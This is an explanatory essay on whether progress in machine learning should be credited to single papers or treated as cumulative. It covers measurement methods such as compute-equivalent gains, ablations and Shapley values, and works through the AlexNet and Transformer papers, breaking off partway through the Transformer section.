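# Cumulative versus paper-level attribution of progress in machine learning

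## What it means to credit a paper with progress

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its systems have improved enormously since about 2012, and researchers disagree about where the improvement came from. Part of it came from hardware and money, since developers used far more computation to train each new generation of systems, and part came from better methods and data. Most of the methods first became public in research papers, so popular histories tend to credit individual papers, such as one for the jump in image recognition in 2012 and another for the Transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all current language models use. On the rival account, such papers are parts of a joint product, and it is doubtful that anyone can say what one part was worth on its own.

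Forecasts depend on how progress is credited. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that if the big efficiency gains appear only on large computers, shortages of energy or chips, or rules that limit computing, could also slow progress in methods. A forecaster who credits the gains to individual ideas has less reason to expect such a slowdown.

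### Two views, and what would count against them

Paper-level attribution means crediting one paper with a stated effect on what AI systems can do, or on when they could do it. For example, someone might claim that a paper halved the cost of training, or that the field would have lost two years without it. On the cumulative view, progress comes mainly from techniques and know-how combining with one another and with computing power over time, so a single paper rarely has a separable effect. Both sides agree that papers contain good ideas, but they disagree about whether an estimate of one paper's effect still holds when the techniques and computing power used alongside it change.

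Evidence can count against either view. Paper-level attribution is less plausible if the gain vanishes once other researchers tune the older method equally well, if it appears only alongside techniques from other papers, or if a second group was about to publish the same thing. The cumulative view is less plausible if a technique gives roughly the same gain in old and new systems, at small and large sizes, and outsiders can reproduce the gain from the published text.

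The cumulative view is really three claims, and they can fail separately.

Techniques are used in combination, and the effect of one can depend on which others are present, which researchers call an interaction. Without interactions, a technique that gives a 2x improvement and another that gives 3x would always give 6x together. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as the conventional assumption and give a reason to doubt it. Adam, a popular optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training), reduces the compute needed to train Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs, the network type that Transformers displaced in language work, used other optimizers.

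The value of a technique also depends on compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, compare this with ordinary algorithms. A method whose running time grows linearly with the size of the problem can still be slower than one whose running time grows quadratically, if the first has a large fixed overhead and the problem is small. They cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who shrank an image Transformer until it used no more compute than an image-recognition network from 1989, and got poor results. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, three techniques that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5x in a small model, while the estimated gain from the Transformer is 10x to 50x at large scale. However, most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to give much the same gain at every size they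 tried.

The remaining claim concerns know-how, the practical knowledge of tuning, engineering and data preparation that papers report partly or not at all. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simpler optimizer than Adam, was inherently worse for training Transformers, but in 2025 a group found settings that left only a very small gap. Gundlach and colleagues used settings that this group recommended, but they still measured a 1.67x advantage for a close variant of Adam and found it nearly impossible to scale up an SGD-trained Transformer when each training step used more than 128 examples. Adam's measured advantage therefore depends heavily on how much effort people have put into SGD. Gundlach's group concedes that undiscovered "golden" settings could shrink other gaps it measured too. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* goes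 further and attributes progress to picking the correct trick, mostly by research taste, and applying it to a big enough model. This is only an opinion, but it describes a skill that is hard to pass on in a paper.

### Invention as recombination

The idea that inventions are combinations is much older than these disputes. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built it into a model of economic growth by comparing research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties, then uses the successful crosses to breed more. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an imaginary case. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and if 1% of them are good, they yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more. By the sixth round there are 153 million candidates. If each costs $1 million to test, the whole US economy of 2020 could pay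 for only 21 million tests a year. From then on, there are more ideas than anyone can test, which is why Weitzman concluded that the limit to growth lies in processing potential ideas into usable form.

Weitzman's argument applies fairly well to machine learning, where a test is a training run and the limited resources are compute and the time of people who know how to set up the run. If Weitzman is right that testing ideas is the bottleneck, some of the credit for a successful idea belongs to whoever had the resources to test it.

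In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones also treats inventions as combinations of existing things. Gutenberg's press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. But Jones lets combinations differ in quality. According to the essay on psychohistory, if quality follows a bell curve, an inventor starting from nothing needs two tries on average to find an improvement. An inventor starting one unit higher needs about six, and one starting five units higher needs more than 3 million. A late improvement may therefore take far more searching than an early one of the same size, and most of that searching never appears in print.

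The economist W. Brian Arthur (2009) made the broader case in *The Nature of Technology*. He uses the term "combinatorial evolution" for the process in which existing technologies form new ones, which then become parts of later ones. His example in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, an essay from the same year, is satellite navigation, which combines satellites, computing chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks. He also describes a simulation he set up with Wolfgang Polak, in which a computer randomly wired together copies of one simple logic circuit and kept any result that met an item on a wish-list. After about 250,000 steps, it had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When they removed the simpler items from the wish-list, the complex circuits never appeared.

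In *Combinatorial evolution*, Arthur (2019) denies that radically new technologies arise from small changes in earlier ones. His view leaves room for giving substantial credit to the person who first combines the right parts, even when every part already existed.

The theory is weak as evidence because almost anything qualifies as a combination. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) noted that earlier work on the subject relied largely on case studies and historical analysis, and used US patent records to measure how common combination is. But if navigation satellites and printing presses are combinations, then so is every machine-learning paper. Calling a paper a combination therefore doesn't show whether it had a separable effect, and researchers need measurements to find that out.

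### How researchers measure a gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it in two ways. The first is to count the operations needed to pass one example through the network, triple that count because working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations as the pass itself, and multiply by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. The second is to multiply training time by the number of processors, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed in actual use, which Erdil and Besiroglu often put at 0.3. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the shortcut that compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number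 of tokens (word fragments) in the training text.

Loss is a model's prediction error on text or images it has not seen, so lower is better. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a long text.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects loss with training compute, model size or data. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

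L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of data. Gundlach and colleagues use E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.58. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes four times the compute and lowers the loss to about 2.41. Because even small reductions in loss take a lot of compute, researchers like to translate differences in loss into compute.

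That translation is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a technique cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown used the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), where they found that reaching the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave the measure its name and a procedure:

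1. Train a model without the technique, using compute C, and record its performance.
2. Record the performance that the same compute C gives with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the older method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5x.

Researchers often get such a number for one part of a finished system by running an ablation. They remove or revert that part, train again, and measure how much worse the result gets.

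The single number depends on several choices, including the scale at which the gain is measured. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. One number describes the technique if f is constant, but if f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent and a quoted figure means little without the compute at which it was measured.

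The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved. Their estimates were 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%. These rates differ by more than a factor of ten, even though they describe the same history of research, because old methods can barely reach the harder target however much compute they use.

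The measured gain also depends on the old method's settings. Hernandez and Brown calculated that their 44x figure would have been 30x if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data. The choice of benchmark can also change the figure greatly. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text at about 5x on science and engineering benchmarks and above 67x on mathematics benchmarks.

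A paper can be important and still show a gain of only about 1x on this measure. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. They also mention methods that teach a model to follow instructions, which make it more useful without making its initial training more efficient.

### One joint gain, several ways to divide it

Even with perfect measurement, there is no single answer to what a paper contributed. For example, suppose a starting recipe (all the choices used to train a model, apart from the data) contains neither of two hypothetical techniques, A and B. Adding A alone gives a 1.2x improvement, adding B alone gives 1.5x, and adding both gives 3x.

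Crediting by addition means crediting each technique with the gain it achieves alone, so A gets 1.2x and B gets 1.5x. These multiply to only 1.8x, which leaves the rest of their combined gain uncredited.

Crediting by removal, like an ablation, starts from the finished recipe and measures how much the gain shrinks when one part is taken out. Without A, the gain falls from 3x to 1.5x, so A gets 3/1.5 = 2x. Without B, it falls to 1.2x, so B gets 3/1.2 = 2.5x. These credits multiply to 5x, well above the actual gain of 3x.

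The excess arises because both removal credits include the interaction between A and B. Without that interaction, A and B would give 1.8x together. They give 3x, so an extra factor of 3/1.8, about 1.67, appears only when both are present. Removing either one eliminates this factor, so each removal credit contains all of it and the product counts it twice. Gundlach and colleagues found such an excess with real techniques, where individual gains multiplied to 21.7x against a measured total of 7.9x. They compare it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in its original car. They call the pattern "sub-multiplicative", which can mislead because the whole is also smaller than the product of the removal credits in the invented example, even though A and B help each other.

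One could instead assign credit by date. If A came first, it gets 1.2x and B gets the remaining 2.5x. If B came first, it gets 1.5x and A gets 2x. The total is right either way, but the later paper gets all the credit for the extra gain from combining the two.

The Shapley value, from game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. Since gains multiply, we average their logarithms. A's share is the square root of 1.2 × 2, about 1.55x, and B's is the square root of 1.5 × 2.5, about 1.94x. These multiply to 3x, with the extra factor split equally between the two techniques.

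| Way of crediting | A | B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.2x | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| Removal | 2.0x | 2.5x | 5.0x |
| By date, A first | 1.2x | 2.5x | 3.0x |
| By date, B first | 2.0x | 1.5x | 3.0x |
| Shapley value, on logarithms | 1.55x | 1.94x | 3.0x |

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data, averaging over the six possible orders of the three factors. They point out that the Shapley value is the only method that combines certain desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the whole and that factors that contribute equally get equal shares.

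The Shapley value is therefore a good way to divide a total, but a poor guide to other questions. An engineer deciding whether to drop A from a working system needs the removal figure, 2x. A developer with the old recipe and time to adopt just one technique needs the figures for adding each technique alone. The Shapley value also gives weight to orders that may make no historical sense, such as B before A when B is a refinement of A. Calculating it requires the result for every combination of techniques. Ten techniques have 1,024 combinations, each of which may need its own training run.

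Measuring a technique's credit by removing it can also understate its contribution. Suppose two techniques do the same job, and each gives a 2x gain alone but they still give only 2x together. Removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a credit of 1x and the gain is attributed to neither. Removal gives too much credit when techniques need one another and too little when they can replace one another. A paper that reports an ablation without saying which case applies omits important information.

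### How much time can a paper save?

Credit can also take the form of dates. Counterfactual timing asks how much later an advance would have come had a given paper not appeared. For the direct effect there is a simple upper limit:

time saved ≤ the smaller of (a) the delay before someone else would have found the technique and (b) ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains in its newsletter that effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better software. If effective compute grows by a factor of r each year, a field that lacks a technique worth a factor of g reaches any given level t years late, where r^t = g. Solving for t gives (b), which is log g / log r. If another group publishes the technique sooner, the field catches up then, which gives (a). Multiple discovery, where two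 or more people or groups find the same idea independently, can make (a) very short.

If a paper delivers a 2x gain in a field whose effective compute grows 10x a year, then (b) is ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30 years, so the paper saves at most about 3.6 months. A hundredfold gain would save at most two years. The 10x rate is illustrative but has some basis in published estimates. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of 4.1x a year for the compute behind notable models and 2.83x a year for efficiency, which multiply to 11.6x and lower the limit for a 2x gain to 3.4 months. The Epoch AI newsletter estimates software progress alone at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Combined with the same 4.1x for compute, that interval gives a limit of 1.6 to 4 months.

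The formula suits techniques that reduce the compute needed for training. But sometimes the older method stops improving before it reaches the level in question, however much compute is added. Then (b) has no finite value, and the only limit is how long someone else would have taken. If a gain depends on scale, the formula must also use the gain at the scale the field had reached at the time, which may be far from the scale in the original paper.

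The formula's larger omission is a paper's effect on attention and investment. It holds the growth rate fixed, as though the field would have had the same researchers and computers without the paper. A paper that leads a company to spend ten times more on training, or draws a thousand students into the subject, changes the growth rate. Those effects could be far larger than 3.6 months, and no ablation can measure them.

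## AlexNet and image recognition, 2012

AlexNet is the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and histories of deep learning often start with the paper about it. The contest's pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million web photographs that human workers had sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. Researchers held the contest yearly from 2010, using a subset with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures whose correct category was not among the five.

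*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million parameters. The team's contest entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million photographs. A single network trained only on the contest's photographs had an error of 18.2%, eight points lower than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers. Training that network took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, a model sold for video games.

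### The ingredients and their dates

Almost every part of AlexNet was older than the paper:

- Convolutional networks (1980 and 1989) slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so that they can find a pattern wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the layout, and Yann LeCun's group later trained such networks with backpropagation.
- Backpropagation (1970 to 1986) works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, so that training can correct all of them at once.
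- The ImageNet dataset (2009) came from Fei-Fei Li's group.
- Graphics processors, or GPUs, do many simple calculations in parallel. Until 2007, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), programmers could use them only by rewriting a problem as graphics operations. Researchers still had a convolutional network running on one by 2006.
- Rectified linear units, or ReLUs (1969, revived in 2010), pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Older units squeezed every input through an S-shaped curve such as tanh.
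- Data augmentation (2003 or earlier) makes extra training examples by shifting, mirroring or recolouring the pictures.
- Dropout (July 2012) switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others. All three AlexNet authors were among the five who introduced it, a few months before the contest.

Backpropagation had disappointed researchers in the 1980s, especially in networks with many layers. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the three authors explain that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computation. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) estimated that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster in twenty years, and that careful GPU code added another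 factor of 50 to 100. No machine-learning paper produced this combined speed-up of at least 3 million times.

### What the paper's ablations measured

The table gives the reductions in error, in percentage points, that Krizhevsky and colleagues reported for AlexNet's components. Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the program's best guess is wrong.

| Component | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
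| One middle convolutional layer | about 2 | not reported |
| Full network on two cards, against a half-width one on one card | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging over ten croppings of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Normalisation (damping a unit when its neighbours are very active) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Recolouring the training pictures | over 1 | not reported |
| Overlapping pooling (a way of summarising neighbouring outputs) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
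| ReLUs | not reported | not reported |
| Dropout | not reported | not reported |
| Random cropping and mirroring in training | not reported | not reported |

The top-1 figures add up to about 8 points, close to AlexNet's lead of 8.2 points over the best earlier published result on the 2010 contest data. The match is a coincidence, because the earlier system was not a neural network and removing parts from AlexNet could not produce it.

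A bigger problem is that the AlexNet paper treats the three parts without figures as essential. Without dropout, or without random cropping, the network overfitted substantially, meaning it learned the training pictures too closely and did worse on new ones. The paper ranks ReLUs as the most important feature of the design, but it tests their effect on training speed, not accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures, a small network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than one with tanh. At the same ratio, AlexNet's five to six days of training would have become 30 to 36.

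These parts depended on one another. ReLUs made a big network practical to train, but the network overfitted, and dropout and cropping limited the overfitting. Dropout would have helped less in a much smaller network. It also became less important within five years, as newer techniques such as batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, provided some of the same protection against overfitting.

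### The GPU networks that came before

A group in Switzerland had already built a similar system. In January 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues described flexible GPU code for convolutional networks in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. They trained the networks with plain backpropagation on distorted copies of the training images. Their computer had two older graphics cards and two GTX 580s, the model that AlexNet later used. They set records on three standard sets of small images.

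The group won a traffic-sign contest later in 2011. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group's research, gives the group's error rate as 0.56%, compared with 1.19% for human test subjects.

By February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues had also trained networks on 938,679 images of handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes. That is nearly as many images as the ImageNet contest supplied, and more classes.

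Larger images account for much of what AlexNet added. The character images were 48 by 48 pixels in grey, or 2,304 numbers each, while AlexNet took in 150,528 numbers per image, about 65 times as many. AlexNet also used dropout, and it used ReLUs where the Swiss networks used tanh. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described its two-GPU layout as "somewhat similar" to the Swiss group's parallel columns, except that the two halves of AlexNet exchanged information in certain layers.

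Some evidence suggests that AlexNet's advantage came from its method as well as its size. On CIFAR-10, the Toronto group reported an 11% error with one four-layer network, while the Swiss group needed to average eight networks to reach 11.21%. Their procedures differed in too many ways to tell which choice explains the result.

Schmidhuber gives AlexNet less credit. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he describes the winning ImageNet system as a variant of his group's GPU network and lists its win among others by such networks. He is right that the two systems are similar, but his group's 2011 paper cites GPU versions of convolutional networks from 2006 and 2009, so by the same reasoning his group's system was also a variant of someone else's.

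### Backpropagation and multiple discovery

Backpropagation has even more claimants. Schmidhuber's chronology, *Who invented backpropagation?*, traces the modern method to computer code by the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. Paul Werbos discussed its use in neural networks in 1974 and applied it to them in 1981. David Parker and Yann LeCun published related work in 1985, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method. Cai and Yuan (2020), in *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, trace the basics to several control theory researchers in the early 1960s.

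This is a case of multiple discovery. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) and argued that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the parts for them. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton called multiple discovery the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries only appear to be exceptions because a second researcher, who was close to the result, stopped after learning that someone else had published it.

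If Merton is right, removing any one discoverer usually delays a discovery only briefly. Backpropagation fits only partly, because the method existed for sixteen years before it became popular. In *backstory of backpropagation*, Liu writes that Linnainmaa had "priority but no paternity", since his 1970 thesis was in Finnish and had no influence on neural-network research. Werbos had both, although he struggled for about a decade to publish. Rumelhart reinvented the method in 1982 without knowing the earlier work. Neural-network research might have changed little without Linnainmaa, but losing the 1986 paper that popularized the method could have delayed the field, even though that paper came last.

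In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton also argued that famous scientists get more recognition than obscure ones for similar work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Merton considered the effect unjust but also useful, because a famous name helps other scientists notice a result.

### The dispute over the Nobel Prize

The dispute over credit intensified when Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded it for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (*Press release*, 2024). Schmidhuber called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a mailing-list thread, *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025). He accused the laureates of republishing, without citation, methods that Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine and Shun-ichi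 Amari in Japan had developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He allowed that the first omissions may have been unintentional, but argued that leaving the original work out of later surveys made them deliberate. He also claimed that neither laureate created any of modern AI's important algorithms.

Hinton had already conceded part of the point about backpropagation in 2020, when, as Cai and Yuan report, he said that he did not invent it. The prologue to the 2017 AlexNet reprint likewise credits several research groups with the discovery and cites Linnainmaa and Werbos. But the Academy cites Hopfield for a memory that can reconstruct patterns and Hinton for the Boltzmann machine, a method that finds properties in data by itself, rather than for backpropagation. Hinton's concession therefore does not answer Schmidhuber's charge about Amari, since a reply would have to address those two models.

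Other critics of the award disagreed about who should have received it. Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, presents the case for Werbos. He accepts that Hinton's influence was profound, but finds it unclear exactly what Hinton won for. Stephen Grossberg, in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, regrets not fighting for the priority of his own models.

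Schmidhuber's objections support the cumulative view less than they seem to. Moving the credit from Hinton to Amari still assigns it to one person. The number of people he lists does support the cumulative view, since they reached similar methods from different starting points. Schmidhuber also has a stake in the outcome, because some of the work he wants credited is his own group's.

### Measuring the progress after AlexNet

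Hernandez and Brown calculated their 44x figure by training later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less. The compute required halved about every 16 months. The networks reduced it in different ways; GoogLeNet, for example, used more compute per pass through the data than AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes.

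In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown attribute efficiency gains to five sources: sparser connections, batch normalisation, residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers), automated search for designs, and better-chosen network sizes. They could not separate these cleanly. They couldn't get ShuffleNet to learn without batch normalisation, so a removal test would credit batch normalisation with the whole gain. The inventors of batch normalisation had reported a 14x saving. Multiplying this by the 4.3x that Hernandez and Brown assign to sparsity gives 60x, but the better version of ShuffleNet, which used both, saved only 25x. Part of the mismatch may arise because the 14x refers to a higher accuracy than AlexNet's.

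Training know-how also contributed. When Hernandez and Brown reduced the size of training corrections more smoothly over the course of training, a network's measured efficiency often rose by two to four times, with no meaningful change in its final accuracy. That gain is nearly as large as GoogLeNet's entire advantage, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of how it was trained. Later retraining of ResNet, a 2015 network, raises the same difficulty.

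The 44x figure leaves out AlexNet's own contribution because AlexNet is the starting point. Hernandez and Brown argue that the step to a new capability can be worth 100x or more, which would favour paper-level attribution. But they did not measure that step for AlexNet, and its size would depend on which earlier system AlexNet is compared with. Hand-designed vision systems might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match AlexNet, while a Swiss-style GPU network would probably have needed far less.

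To divide the progress among algorithms, compute and data, Erdil and Besiroglu took published results for more than a hundred ImageNet models and fitted this formula, shown here without its noise term:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), accuracy means top-1 accuracy, and compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's. For AlexNet, the year and logarithm terms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or about 61%, compared with a true accuracy of about 63%. Changing only the year to 2015 raises the prediction to about 69%, and that rise counts as algorithmic progress under the formula.

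The coefficients also give a speed. Algorithms double effective compute every ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred estimate, from repeatedly resampling the data, is nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25. They then used Shapley values to split the improvement between pairs of models:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
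| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the overall progress to algorithms, 45% to compute and 10% to data. The split depends heavily on which pair of models is compared, and algorithms mattered more in the early years.

None of these percentages can be attributed to any one paper. "Algorithms" here means whatever made models better over time, including unpublished tuning and faster software libraries. Erdil and Besiroglu also had too little data to estimate anything finer than a constant yearly rate, which cannot show a jump caused by a particular paper. Some alternative fits were nearly as good as the one they chose. The data cell is empty because AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs, so data gets no credit for the improvement between them.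 Both networks still depended on ImageNet, and whether datasets drive breakthroughs is a separate dispute.

### Did AlexNet redirect the field?

Defenders of paper-level attribution can accept all of this and still argue that AlexNet changed what researchers worked on. Before 2012, most computer-vision researchers thought vision systems needed careful design by hand. Around the time of the contest, a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks, and the reviewers thought it therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a year or two of AlexNet's win, the vision community had switched to deep networks, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three.

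Two earlier cases serve as rough controls for this claim. The Swiss group won its traffic-sign contest in 2011 with a deep network on GPUs and beat human test subjects, but the field did not switch to deep networks. Many vision researchers regarded the small-image benchmarks of the time as toys. ImageNet had hosted contests since 2010, but these did not prompt a switch either while hand-designed systems were winning. The field switched when a deep network won by a wide margin on a dataset that sceptics respected. If both the network and the dataset were necessary, a Shapley division gives each half the credit. In their 2017 epilogue to the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton are more generous to others. They give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks and say that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues supplied "the essential missing ingredient".

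Without AlexNet, hand-designed systems would probably have needed years to match its results. Their best top-5 error on the 2010 contest data had fallen from 28.2% to 25.7% by 2012, and at that pace they would have needed about seven more years to reach AlexNet's 17.0%. The switch to deep networks could have come sooner if another group was about to enter one in the contest. By early 2012 the Swiss group had the GPU code, the same model of graphics card and experience with nearly a million training images. A delay of one or two years therefore seems more likely than seven, though this is a guess. The Swiss group might not have entered the contest, and without ReLUs and dropout it might have won by too little to persuade anyone.

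Even a short delay could have mattered, because so much followed AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Much of that growth would presumably have happened without AlexNet. AlexNet's share is the difference between the growth that happened and the same growth starting a year or two later.

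## The Transformer paper, 2017

AlexNet had a close forerunner with most of the same parts. The Transformer is a harder case for the cumulative view, because its advantage over the networks it replaced was large and seems to grow with compute. Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues developed it at Google and presented it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a system for machine translation.

### How the two kinds of network read text

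Before the Transformer, most of the leading translation systems were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each token it updates every number in the memory by this rule:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token and its previous output. If the forget gate for a stored value stays at 0.9, about 12% of that value remains after 20 tokens. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (Cheng, Dong and Lapata, 2016) points out that such a network has to compress everything it has read into one memory, so it handles long texts poorly.

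LSTMs are also slow to train. The memory after token 100 depends on the memory after token 99, so the computer has to work through each text in order. This leaves much of a GPU's capacity for parallel work idle.

Self-attention has no running memory. Every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares one token's query with every token's key by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the average of all the values under those weights. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

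Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for the whole text, and d is the length of a key. If a token's scaled scores against three words are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first word contributes most to the output.

Within a layer, no token's result depends on another token's result, so a GPU can process the whole text as a few large matrix multiplications. During training, the full text is already available, so the model can predict every token at the same time, as long as a mask hides later tokens from each prediction. The trained model still generates text one token at a time.

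For a text of n tokens, with d now standing for the length of the list that represents each token, the costs grow as follows:

| | Self-attention | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per layer | n² × d | n × d² |
| Steps that must happen in sequence | constant | n |
| Longest path between two tokens | constant | n |

With 512-dimensional representations, a self-attention layer needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-token document. Self-attention therefore suits translation, where texts are short.

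### Parts that existed before 2017

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) brought attention into translation. In earlier neural systems, one recurrent network (the encoder) compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, and another (the decoder) wrote the translation from it. Attention let the decoder use all the source words and weight them afresh for each word it wrote. With the same data and training procedure, this raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human ones.

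Cheng and colleagues applied attention within a single text in January 2016. Their LSTM could attend to its own earlier states, a form of self-attention. This reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 115 to 108 on a standard text benchmark. But the network still processed one token at a time.

Five months later, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, used attention without any recurrence. Their model classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It matched the 86.3% accuracy of Cheng's network with about a ninth of the parameters, and adding self-attention raised accuracy to 86.8%. Parikh and colleagues called the method "trivially parallelizable". But the model made little use of word order. From a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with a dog inside, it wrongly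 inferred that the dog was pulling the carriage. One of the four researchers, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in the project that produced the Transformer.

Other parts of the Transformer came from less closely related work. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used residual connections to train image networks of up to 152 layers. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced a way to rescale a layer's signals that was very effective at stabilising recurrent networks, which the Transformer would displace. The Adam optimizer dates from 2014. Two convolutional translation systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already dropped recurrence to allow training in parallel, but they needed more operations to connect two words the further apart the words were.

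### What Vaswani and colleagues added

The main step was to remove both recurrence and convolution from a full translation system, so that information could move between words only through attention. Vaswani and colleagues believed theirs was the first such system to do this. It also needed some smaller inventions:

- Multi-head attention runs eight small attention calculations side by side, for about the cost of one large one, so that a token can draw on different words for different purposes.
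- Dividing the scores by √d keeps them in a moderate range. Without this, large scores can push almost all the weight onto one token, which leaves very little signal for training.
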